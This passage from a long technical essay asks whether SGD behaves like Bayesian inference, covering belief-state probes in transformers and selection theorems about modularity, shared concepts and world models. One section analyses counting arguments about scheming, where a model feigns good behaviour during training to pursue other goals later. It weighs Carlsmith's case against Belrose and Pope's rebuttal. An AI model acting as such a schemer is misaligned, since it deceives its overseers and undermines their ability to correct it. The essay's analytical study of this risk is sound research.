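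The construction processes one example at a time. Averaging many examples mixes their information, and Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full dataset, with a little noise added to each step, can't learn random parities in polynomial time from any starting point. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that SGD can simulate any learner that uses examples if its gradients are precise enough for the batch size, but can do no more than a statistical-query learner if they are too coarse. These results make it very hard to prove that SGD is weak in general. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), unconditional lower bounds against general SGD would settle major open questions about computational complexity.

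We can infer little from this result about the networks that developers train, however. Barzilai and Shamir describe the network that learns parities as "highly synthetic", and Abbe and colleagues exclude such networks from their conjecture. The designer has in effect already written the learning algorithm, and SGD runs it. Even this network couldn't learn a pseudorandom function, since no efficient algorithm can. Still, the proof means that a claim about what SGD can't find has to specify the architecture and the starting weights.

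### An optimum that training doesn't reach

A theorem about most optima can be true of a task and still fail to predict the result of training. Suppose a theorem states that most networks with zero training error contain a component that computes the parity of 10 bits out of 100. With 100,000 examples, the theorem would hold if the parity had a volume well above 2^(−100,000), because few other functions would fit so many labels by chance. Nearly all of the posterior would then belong to networks with the component. Singhal and colleagues' transformer also had zero training error, but its near-chance accuracy on new examples shows that it hadn't learned the parity. This failure illustrates the critics' objection to comparing SGD with Solomonoff induction.

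An engineer would notice this failure by testing the network on new examples. Nayebi's theorems wouldn't mislead anyone either, because the network's regret would be high. The danger is greater when an easier solution performs just as well everywhere.

Suppose a pump has 12 switches and fails when an odd number of three particular switches are open. One network could track those three switches, and another memorize the right answer for each of the 4,096 combinations. If the first solution requires 200 bits of the weights to be right and the second requires 4,096, the posterior favours the first by 2^3,896 to 1. But if SGD memorized the answers first, it would have no errors left to produce a gradient that might lead it to the first solution.

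With only 12 switches, SGD would probably find the right three quickly. If a structure required a larger leap, SGD might learn the table instead, unless a penalty on large weights or some other pressure later moved the network away from the table. Conversely, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) points out that a basin with a vanishing volume can still attract many runs if the slopes around it lead there. To predict whether training will produce some structure, a theorist therefore needs to estimate how many features SGD would have to find at once and whether an easier solution would reduce the loss first.

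## Do trained networks themselves reason as Bayesians?

If a network reaches a low enough loss across many prediction tasks, its answers must be close to a Bayesian's. This follows from the loss function, so it doesn't depend on how SGD or any other process set the weights. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) describes networks trained on many related tasks in these Bayesian terms, and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof.

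### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose every training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal odds. The network sees the flips so far and forecasts the next one. After heads, heads, tails, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a 0.8 coin and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a 0.2 coin. The posterior probability of a 0.8 coin is therefore 0.128/0.160 = 0.8, and the best forecast of heads is

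0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Nobody tells the network which coin it has. But of all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, 68% continue with heads. If the network gives heads a probability of q, its average log loss on these sequences is

−0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.68. A network that settled on the likelier coin and forecast 0.8 would have a loss of 0.667 instead of 0.627. The same reasoning applies after any other series of flips. In general, if z is whatever the network can't observe about its task, c is what it has seen so far and y is what comes next, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is

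Σ_z P(y | z, c) P(z | c)

The prior in this calculation is the mix of coins in the training data. If nine coins in ten had been 0.8 coins, the best forecast after the same three flips would have been 0.78. The calculation uses no prior over weights, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't claim a Bayesian posterior over weights. The claim that trained networks reason as Bayesians therefore doesn't depend on the claim that training is Bayesian.

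*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) lists two conditions for Bayesian behaviour: some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian forecasts, and training must find it. The second is a form of the optimality claim. Judging how close a network has come to the Bayesian forecasts can be hard, because other rules sometimes give almost the same ones. After heads, heads, tails, a network that forecast the share of heads so far would give 0.667, with a loss only 0.0004 above the minimum. After three heads, though, it would forecast heads with certainty, while the Bayesian forecast is 0.79. A good test has to include cases where the rules give clearly different forecasts.

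### Tasks with known posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues built such tests, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, and trained small transformers on them. In one, each sequence follows a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto the same 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, far too many to memorise. The network receives some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a new symbol. A Bayesian spreads the probability evenly over the partners not yet taken, so when four remain, each gets 25% and the forecast has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy of the transformer's forecasts differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average.

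Another task used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. A Bayesian predicts the next symbol by tracking the probability of each hidden state. Each sequence used a new five-state process and began with a description of it. A transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50 symbols. The error rose smoothly beyond the training length, which suggests that the network had learned a general way of updating.

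Agarwal and colleagues then compared architectures. Mamba and LSTM networks both carry a fixed-size state from one step to the next, but Mamba's updates depend on the input more flexibly. The plain feedforward network received the whole sequence at once. In the recall task, each network had to find the stored partner of a given symbol.

| Architecture | Error on one-to-one rules | Error on hidden Markov models | Recall accuracy |
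| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | Chance |

The Bayesian optimum for each task was the same for every architecture, but some architectures fell far short of it. The experiment can't show whether the LSTM couldn't represent the right forecasts or whether training failed to find them. The ranking may also depend on tuning, because the transformer in this table had about 650 times the error of the one above on hidden Markov models, although the two were almost the same size.

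Trained networks can fail in very specific ways. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained transformers on rules that map 16 symbols to one another. Each rule was equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same number of places round a circle, or an arbitrary one-to-one rule. After one input-output pair, an arbitrary rule has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the same shift on the next pair. Two pairs that fit a single shift therefore give odds of 15 to 1 for a rotation, and three give 210 to 1.

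A transformer learned to make this inference with an average error of 0.12 bits when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new arbitrary names in every sequence and listed their order at the start. Renaming doesn't change the Bayesian predictions, but the transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger also failed. Other rules required no arithmetic and only paired symbols, so that if A leads to B then B leads to A. On these rules, the error was about 0.01 bits with either kind of symbol. A network can therefore approximate Bayesian inference almost perfectly for one family of hypotheses and poorly for another, even when Bayes' rule is no harder to apply to the second.

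### Testing language models with their own predictions

Large language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains this the same way as the coin example: training on many sequences produces a predictor that adapts through its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. But nobody knows the mix of tasks in ordinary text, so we can't calculate the posterior a language model should have.

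Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested whether language models' forecasts are consistent with one another. In the coin example, the forecast for the fourth flip is 0.68. The fifth flip comes from the same coin, so its forecast should also be 0.68 until the fourth flip is known. If the fourth lands heads, the forecast for the fifth rises to 0.765, and if it lands tails, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is

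0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

Statisticians call a series of forecasts a martingale if it doesn't drift on average. A forecaster who answered 0.85 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.74, and so would become more confident of heads just by imagining flips.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in the several language models they tested is not Bayesian. They gave the models a list of 50 coin flips, had them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. Over 25 further flips, most of the models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, they strayed more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with a list of invented patients' symptoms and diagnoses. As the prompt grew longer, the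 uncertainty of two models shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The martingale property holds for a Bayesian who is sure that the order of the data is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was wearing down might give heads a higher probability on flip 150 than on flip 51, and would then fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. Language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters, so they may give such hypotheses some weight. The failures do show that the models did not treat the flips as interchangeable, although the flips were.

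Small errors also accumulate over a long continuation. A model that strays at 1% of steps will stray at least once in 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. They add that GPT-3.5 may have done worse than the largest GPT-3 because it was further trained to follow instructions. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

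Passing the test would not have been conclusive either, because a rule can pass without using the fact that only two kinds of coin exist. One such rule uses the share of heads so far as its forecast of the probability that the next flip is heads. After heads, heads, tails, the forecast is 2/3. It will become 3/4 if the next flip is heads and 1/2 if it is tails, and these average 2/3 when weighted by the current forecast.

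More direct comparisons have been rough. Dalal and colleagues tried some of their tasks on leading language models and found qualitatively Bayesian behaviour, with errors about 55 times those of a small transformer trained for those tasks. They could see only the models' five most likely outputs and took few samples, so they treat the figure as indicating the direction of the difference, not its exact size.

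All these experiments compare outputs, and outputs that match Bayesian predictions don't show how the network produced them. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. Bayes' rule describes the ideal solution to a problem of inference. Psychologists use it to predict people's judgements without assuming that neurons multiply probabilities, and it can describe a network that uses some other procedure just as well. Ortega and colleagues are similarly careful when they write that such learners behave "as if they had a probabilistic model".

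### Belief states inside transformers

Researchers look for a posterior inside a network by training a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. They call the posterior over hidden states the belief state. In a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the process is in a particular state. For one such process, Mess3, the belief states that an observer can reach form a fractal.

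A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, recovered this fractal from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the probe.

In Mess3, however, the belief state and the forecast of the next symbol carry the same information, so a probe that found one would find the other. The same is true of the coin example, where the forecast is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the posterior. Another of their processes separates the belief state from the forecast. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. The forecast for the second bit is 50% whatever the first was, but a network that had lost the first bit couldn't forecast the third.

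The transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its representations of belief states matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of variation explained. For distances between next-symbol forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The probe needed activations from all the layers together. Keeping these distinctions fits the Gooder Regulator Theorem well, because the later symbols correspond to Y, the input that arrives after the memory has formed. A network that will make many later forecasts benefits from distinguishing beliefs even when they give the same forecast for the next symbol.

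Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Since perfect performance doesn't require a linear representation, something else must help explain why trained transformers have one, perhaps the inductive bias of SGD.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at the Mess3 fractal. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on older ones. For the coin, whose bias doesn't change, the equivalent method starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 for every heads and subtracts 0.3 for every tails. After heads,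 heads, tails it gives 0.8, which is correct. After three heads it gives 1.4, which is too high to be a probability; the true posterior is 0.985. In the trained transformers, the pattern after attention differed from the true one, but the feedforward layer that followed brought it close, so the network reached a nearly Bayesian belief without applying Bayes' rule step by step.

### Does the network use the posterior?

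A probe may find a posterior that plays no part in the network's output. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers use the belief states to perform Bayesian updates. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six open language models with up to about 9 billion weights. Their prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study, and they used only processes that the language models could predict well.

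Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered them more accurately than any linear function of the correct next-letter probabilities could. Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief state. The model's forecast moved to the one that the new belief state implied, and when they changed the later layers, it was sometimes as accurate as an ordinary forecast. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not move the model's output towards that forecast.

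This is the best evidence so far that language models use something like a posterior, but the intervention may have worked only because it altered a stored forecast, since changing a belief state usually changes the next-letter forecast too. Balcells and colleagues also tried changing the belief state in a direction that left the immediate forecast alone. The change carried through to later layers, but they say it is unresolved whether it affects forecasts at later positions. In the three-bit process, the corresponding test would be to switch the stored first bit, check that the forecast for the second stays at 50%, and see whether the forecast for the third reverses.

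Their choice of processes also limits the result. When a wider range of settings was tested, the activations in some of them showed no more about the belief state than short-range patterns would produce. Some of the findings were weak or absent in the smallest language model.

### Posteriors that a probe can read from a copy

*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) reports that being able to read a posterior from a network can be very weak evidence that the network reasons as a Bayesian. Its networks, with a hidden layer of 200 units, learned to combine noisy signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. In one task, the network had to estimate a single quantity that both groups responded to. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable signal. For example, if one signal reads 10 and the other reads 16 with twice the variance,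 the best estimate is 12.

Probes could decode the posterior from the hidden layer. But in most of the networks, that layer also kept nearly all the information in the inputs, much like a comparison network that copied its inputs into the hidden layer. A probe can calculate the posterior from such a copy, so the probe may be doing the inference instead of the network. In the coin example, a probe could also decode the posterior from a hidden layer that only listed the flips. The networks also did not consistently generalise to signal strengths outside their training range. In those that began with small weights, the posterior was not consistently easier for a linear probe to decode than it would be from a copy of the inputs.

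The tasks may partly explain the difference from Shai and colleagues' results. These networks were trained to minimise squared error on a single estimate, which only requires the posterior mean. Distinguishing two posteriors with the same mean but different widths would not reduce that error. Transformers that predict a whole series of symbols need information for many later predictions, and their loss depends on the full probabilities. The probes also differed. The ones used to read the posteriors from these networks were nonlinear, so they could do more of the calculation themselves.

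### What the Gooder Regulator Theorem predicts

The theorem concerns the smallest memory that allows optimal choices. When its conditions hold, it makes different predictions about Bayesian outputs, posteriors that a probe can read and posteriors that the network uses:

| Finding | What the theorem implies | In the coin example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian outputs | It assumes optimal choices from the start | The forecast after heads, heads, tails is 0.68 |
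| A posterior that a probe can read | Some probe can read it, but perhaps not a linear one | Posteriors of 0.8 and 0.5 have different memory states |
| A posterior that the network uses | Changing the memory state changes some later choice | Switching to the state for 0.2 changes the forecast to 0.32 |
| No surplus information | Observations with the same posterior share a memory state | Heads, and heads, heads, tails, share a state |

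Like the pump inspector's switch, the memory doesn't have to contain probabilities. For the coin, it could store the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference is 1 after a single heads and also after heads, heads, tails, and the posterior is 0.8 in both cases.

The prediction in the last row is the hardest for trained networks to meet because the usual loss can't favour the smaller of two memories like the pump inspector's. A penalty on large weights doesn't solve this, since it doesn't measure information. A memory that marks a rattle with 0.1 and a smell with 0.2 has smaller activations than one that uses 1 and 2, but without noise it distinguishes the rattle from the smell just as well.

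Some researchers have proposed that SGD compresses information in a late phase of training, after the network has fitted its data. The networks that combined noisy signals, which were trained with Adam, showed no such phase. In one task, some of them compressed their inputs early in training, but this compression soon disappeared as the posterior became easier to read.

Balcells and colleagues' language models also stored more than the theorem's ideal memory would. A linear probe on a model's activations could recover the belief states of a related process, with different settings, more accurately than anyone could from the belief states of the process that produced the text. This would have been impossible if the activations had contained only the true posterior. The extra information isn't surprising, since a transformer has little need to compress the past.

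*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that an information bottleneck can force the use of a model. A recurrent network's fixed-size state is a kind of bottleneck, but the LSTM that Agarwal and colleagues trained still failed on hidden Markov models. Limiting a network's memory makes a compact posterior more useful, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

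## Which conclusions drawn from selection theorems does the gap weaken?

The Gooder Regulator Theorem predicts a compact memory only if something in training favours small memories. SGD might do this if it chooses among networks roughly as a Bayesian would. Arguments that training produces modular networks, or networks that feign good behaviour, depend heavily on SGD being roughly Bayesian, while theorems about shared concepts and about world models barely depend on it.

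### Modularity from broad optima

Wentworth expects the most important selection theorems to be about broad optima. His reason, given in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), is that neither natural selection nor gradient descent can reach a design, however good, if everything near it is bad. He then argues that broad optima should be modular, meaning made of parts that exchange little information.

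One of his arguments counts free directions. If a part of a network has far more weights than outputs to the other parts, many changes to those weights will leave its outputs unchanged, so the loss stays low. Other researchers have objected that this is just as true of a network with no parts. A crude count supports their objection, because it gives a split network no more free directions than an unsplit one. Suppose a network has 2,000 weights and five outputs, which must stay correct on 100 training examples. That makes 500 constraints and leaves 1,500 free directions. Suppose the network is then split into two halves, with five numbers passing from one to the other. If those numbers must also stay fixed on every example, there are 1,000 constraints and only 1,000 free directions. If the halves can change them together, there are 1,500 free directions again.

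Another of Wentworth's arguments uses calculus. Near a minimum with two weights, let a and b be the curvatures of the loss along each weight, and let c measure how strongly the weights interact. The loss is then

½aθ₁² + ½bθ₂² + cθ₁θ₂

and the matrix of its second derivatives has the determinant ab − c². Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum. Since interaction lowers the determinant, he concluded that optima are broadest when parts interact little. A reader pointed out that with a single weight, a larger second derivative means a narrower minimum. Wentworth conceded that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and had the argument exactly backwards.

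The region where the loss is within ε of the minimum has area 2πε/√(ab − c²), so a smaller determinant means a larger area. With a = b = 1, an interaction of c = 0.9 makes the region 2.3 times as large as it would be with no interaction.

One proposed fix is to use the inverse of the matrix, which describes how far each weight can move when the other can adjust to compensate. Comparing designs with equal spreads, measured this way, does reverse the result.

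| What the two designs have in common | Area without interaction | Area with strong interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature along each weight | 1 | 2.3 |
| Spread of each weight | 1 | 0.44 |

The answer depends on which quantity is held fixed, and training fixes neither. In a large network the determinant is usually zero because some directions are flat, so a theorist would instead have to show that modular solutions have a lower learning coefficient λ. Some researchers have suggested that they might, because broad regions seem to belong to networks that discard information about their inputs, and a module passes on only a small summary of what happens inside it. This argument is worth following up, but it is not a proof.

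Nobody has yet proved that broad optima are modular. If someone did, and SGD sampled from the posterior, volume would directly favour modular networks. If SGD doesn't sample from the posterior, the argument has to rely on Wentworth's claim that training can only find broad optima. But the width of a basin near its bottom doesn't determine how many starting points lead into it. Batch noise does tend to shake the weights out of narrow minima, so some preference for broad optima would probably remain, though nobody could say how strong it was. The proof would then support only a tendency towards modularity, rather than a prediction that trained networks will be modular.

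Wentworth also has an argument for modularity that doesn't depend on volume. In simulations of evolution, modular systems appear when the goals vary in a modular way, so that one part of the task changes while the rest stays the same. The argument requires varied training data, but it doesn't require SGD to be Bayesian. Wentworth knew of no general theorem for it. Biology may not support a link between modularity and broad optima. A change to a single gene can turn a fly's antennae into legs, which suggests that modules may be useful because they let a small mutation have a large, coordinated effect, whereas small changes have little effect in a broad optimum.

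### Counting arguments about scheming

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a common pattern of reasoning in the field: we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known example concerns scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

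Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score high, such as wanting gold coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now and wait for a chance to pursue the goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would get a high reward, so other things being equal, SGD should select a schemer.

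Carlsmith acknowledges that "more" needs a measure but doesn't settle on one. Volume is the natural candidate if the training-level claim holds. He cites Mingard and colleagues' experiments on a different question, whether the path of training matters. The experiments suggest that SGD acts roughly as if it sampled from the posterior. If so, the order in which SGD builds a model doesn't matter, and a theorist can compare schemers with non-schemers by their final properties alone. Carlsmith treats the experiments as weak evidence that the path doesn't matter, but he guesses that it does.

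When volume is the measure, we can infer very little from the number of goals. If 1,000 goals lead to scheming, each with a volume of 2^(−60), and a single harmless goal has a volume of 2^(−45), the posterior favours the harmless goal over all the scheming goals combined by about 33 to 1.

The training-level claim also changes how much a small difference in complexity matters. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Picking out a concept of average simplicity takes at most 50 bits, so a schemer with a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the advantage is plausibly tiny, which is right if the saving is one of capacity. But if those 50 bits restrict the weights, they cut the volume by a factor of 2^50, and a Bayesian SGD would favour the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The same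 arithmetic applies to any extra complexity that scheming requires. If working out when to cooperate and when to defect took 80 extra bits, the schemer would be 30 bits more complex overall and the odds would swing to about a billion to 1 against it, though nobody has measured either the 50 bits or the 80.

Carlsmith is also wary of huge ratios. He notes that even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like one, 100 gradient steps could overcome the ratio if each step halved the remaining possibilities and something made SGD favor a non-schemer. A schemer's extra deliberation could do that by making it slightly worse at its tasks. This point has a Bayesian version. If the deliberation raised the loss by 0.00001 per example, the posterior would overcome odds of 2^100 to 1 after about 7 million examples, but if it didn't raise the loss, no amount of data would help.

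### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so SGD should select one that overfits.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from a training set of 992 questions. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly. Practically all of these functions fail on new sums, yet the trained network generalised. This isn't because networks can't represent the bad functions. In separate work, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else, and found such networks close in weight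 space to the ones that ordinary SGD reaches. On new examples, where chance is 50%, the bad networks scored below 53% and the ordinary one scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to land up. But it implies that dice should often come to rest on a corner if it is applied to the angle at which they rest. Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

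Evan Hubinger, whose work Carlsmith draws on, replied that the parody is wrong to count each function only once. A simple function can be implemented in an enormous number of ways, since a short program can carry any amount of unused code. Counting implementations instead favours the networks that generalise. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' random networks, for example, a single simple function out of some 10³⁸ took up about 1% of weight space.

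The reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it gives up a good deal.

Once volume replaces the number of goals, the argument for scheming requires an estimate of how much weight space schemers occupy, and a long list of possible goals doesn't provide one. A critic in the same discussion asked what counting still contributes, since it works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, but here the chances differ enormously. A defender answered that counting and simplicity are equivalent. A program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and it has more volume because the bits it leaves unspecified can take any value.

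In experiments with the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. This is good evidence against naive counting but poor evidence about scheming, because the agents were far too simple to pretend to have the intended goal.

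Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the hazy counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason against it. Belrose and Pope think their parody defeats this version too. Alex Turner agrees in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), saying that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence. But the hazy version is a much weaker claim, and the parody mainly shows that evidence can override such a presumption, as the abundant evidence on overfitting does.

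If the training-level claim fails, the strict argument can't use volume as its measure and loses most of its force. This doesn't make scheming unlikely, because Carlsmith also has arguments about the path training takes. A partly trained model may have a goal that gets less than the full reward, and SGD may then turn it into a schemer if that is the nearest improvement. If many possible goals lead to scheming, one of them is more likely to be nearest, just as the nearest restaurant in a town with 100 Chinese restaurants and 10 Mexican ones is probably Chinese. That doesn't hold if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood, and schemers' goals may be clustered like that because they all have to extend beyond the current episode. SGD also needs each small change to increase reward, and a slightly longer time horizon may not. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but he thinks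 scheming is more likely if the path matters than if it doesn't.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents concerns when two agents with different models of the world must share a concept. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two batches of observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

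- Given Λ, the batches are independent of each other.
- Either batch alone is enough to work out Λ.

The coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 comes very close to meeting both conditions if each batch has 100 flips. The two batches are independent once we know the bias, and 100 flips are almost always enough to identify it.

Suppose a second Bayesian agent makes the same predictions using its own latent, M, which also makes the batches independent. Given M, the value of Λ we compute from X₁ is independent of the value we compute from X₂. But the two values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant. So M determines Λ, the bias of the coin, though it may also contain other information.

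This guarantee concerns Bayesian agents, however they arose, so it doesn't depend on the training-level claim. Applying it to a network requires the model-level claim that the network's activations work as latents in a probabilistic model. Part of the guarantee holds without this claim. Let M be the activations that carry everything the network retains from X₁ when it predicts X₂. If the network's predictions for the whole of X₂ are optimal, M must contain all the information in X₁ that is relevant to X₂. The two batches are then independent given M, so the same proof applies.

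Without the model-level claim, the conclusion weakens from shared concepts to shared information. M could be just a list of the first 100 flips. That list determines the bias, but a network that stores it need not have anything like a separate concept of bias. An engineer who hoped to find human concepts inside a network would still need the kind of evidence Balcells and colleagues collected when they changed a represented belief and saw the forecasts change.

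Real networks also don't predict optimally, so they can omit latents that hardly affect the loss. Supporters of the theory expect the most widespread latents to matter most. For example, what all cats have in common is relevant in more places than the genome of one cat. That is a sensible guess about which concepts a network will learn, but it isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs on which two networks make different predictions, as two SGD runs may do outside their training data.

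### World models from performance

Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved that sufficiently capable agents must contain world models. Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents that keep performing well when their environment changes in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A later result covers agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. Both proofs recover the model from the agent's choices.

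A simplified version shows how an observer can infer a probability from an agent's choices. A lever opens a door 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, an agent must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. A good agent chooses "more than 6" when k = 6, which succeeds 65% of the time, and switches to "at most 7" when k = 7, which succeeds 62% of the time. From this switch alone, an observer can infer that the lever opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

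The agent doesn't have to be perfect to switch at the right place. Choosing wrongly at k = 7 would give it a 38% chance of success instead of 62%, a regret of 38%, so an agent whose regret stays below 5% on every such question must switch correctly.

Like Nayebi's theorems, these results start from performance, so they would lose nothing if SGD turned out to be nothing like Bayesian sampling.

These results require the agent to perform well across the whole range of goals or changes used in the proof. A network that performs well only on its training distribution doesn't qualify. Researchers can test for this, though only on a sample of the possible goals. The conclusion also concerns what information the agent contains, not how it is stored. An agent that looked up every choice in a table would contain a world model in this sense, because an observer could recover the lever's probability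 from the table. Theorists who want a separate component that predicts the future need a further reason to expect one. Inductive bias is the obvious candidate, but relying on it may bring back the training-level claim.

### What does "selecting for" leave out?

Turner objects to this style of argument more generally. He thinks that saying training "selects for" a property hides the question of how training's updates would produce it. A gunsmith who knew about natural selection but little about animals might reason that wolves will evolve rifles, because wolves with rifles would do better than other wolves. Rifles would help wolves, but no series of mutations would produce a rifle.

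SGD can only learn from what happens during training. Turner imagines a glitch in the game StarCraft that awards a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions. A policy that maximised reward would use it. But even an agent with a 90% chance of getting each action right would complete the sequence only once in about 50 trillion attempts, so in practice no update would reinforce it.

Turner also points out that the same feedback selects for many properties equally. For example, rewarding a model for human approval selects for "seek approval" and "seek approval until next year" equally. Replying that the second goal is more complicated is already an argument about inductive bias, and Turner thinks theorists should make such arguments openly. He allows that they might be able to repair selection arguments, but only by going into the details of training that the arguments were supposed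 to avoid.

The objection is strong against theorems about optima, as the transformer that failed to learn a ten-bit parity shows. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues' theorems because they assume good performance, which an engineer can check. It is also weaker if researchers can train many networks and see that the property varies among them, because some mechanism must then cause the variation.

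A defender of selection arguments can reply that the details of the updates seldom matter. On this view, the architecture supplies most of a network's inductive bias by giving some functions far more volume in parameter space than others, so any reasonable optimiser will find similar functions. Mingard and colleagues' results give this some support, since the functions found by four different optimisers all correlated with the posterior. Whether that correlation is close enough for a selection argument depends on the odds that the argument relies on.

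### How large must the odds be?

Let A and B be two internal structures that fit the training data equally well. Then

SGD odds of A = volume odds of A × accessibility factor

where the accessibility factor is the number of runs that reach A per unit of its volume, divided by the same ratio for B. In the example of 1,000 weight settings, the volume odds were 9 to 1 and the SGD odds 1.5 to 1, so the factor was 1/6.

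If the factor could be anything from 1/100 to 100, the volume odds would leave these possibilities:

| Volume odds in favour of A | SGD odds | Share of runs that produce A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 1 | Between 1 to 10 and 1,000 to 1 | 9% to 99.9% |
| 100 to 1 | Between even and 10,000 to 1 | 50% to 99.99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | Between 10 to 1 and 100,000 to 1 | 91% to 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | Between 10,000 to 1 and 100,000,000 to 1 | At least 99.99% |

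The defence works only when one structure has much more volume than the alternatives. If the volume odds are 1,000 to 1, a theorist can ignore the difference between SGD and Bayes and still predict the right structure. At 10 to 1, the odds are not enough to predict it.

A limit of 100 is a reasonable guess for simple tasks. On handwritten digits, the probability of a common function under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. Two such differences in opposite directions would shift the odds between two functions by a factor of up to 100. On harder tasks the limit looks too low. The difference between error rates of 75% and 5% in Mingard's CIFAR-10 experiment shifts the odds of an error by a factor of 57 for one image, and by more than 3,000 for two images together if the errors are independent. Some of the shift may come from the Gaussian process rather than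 from SGD.

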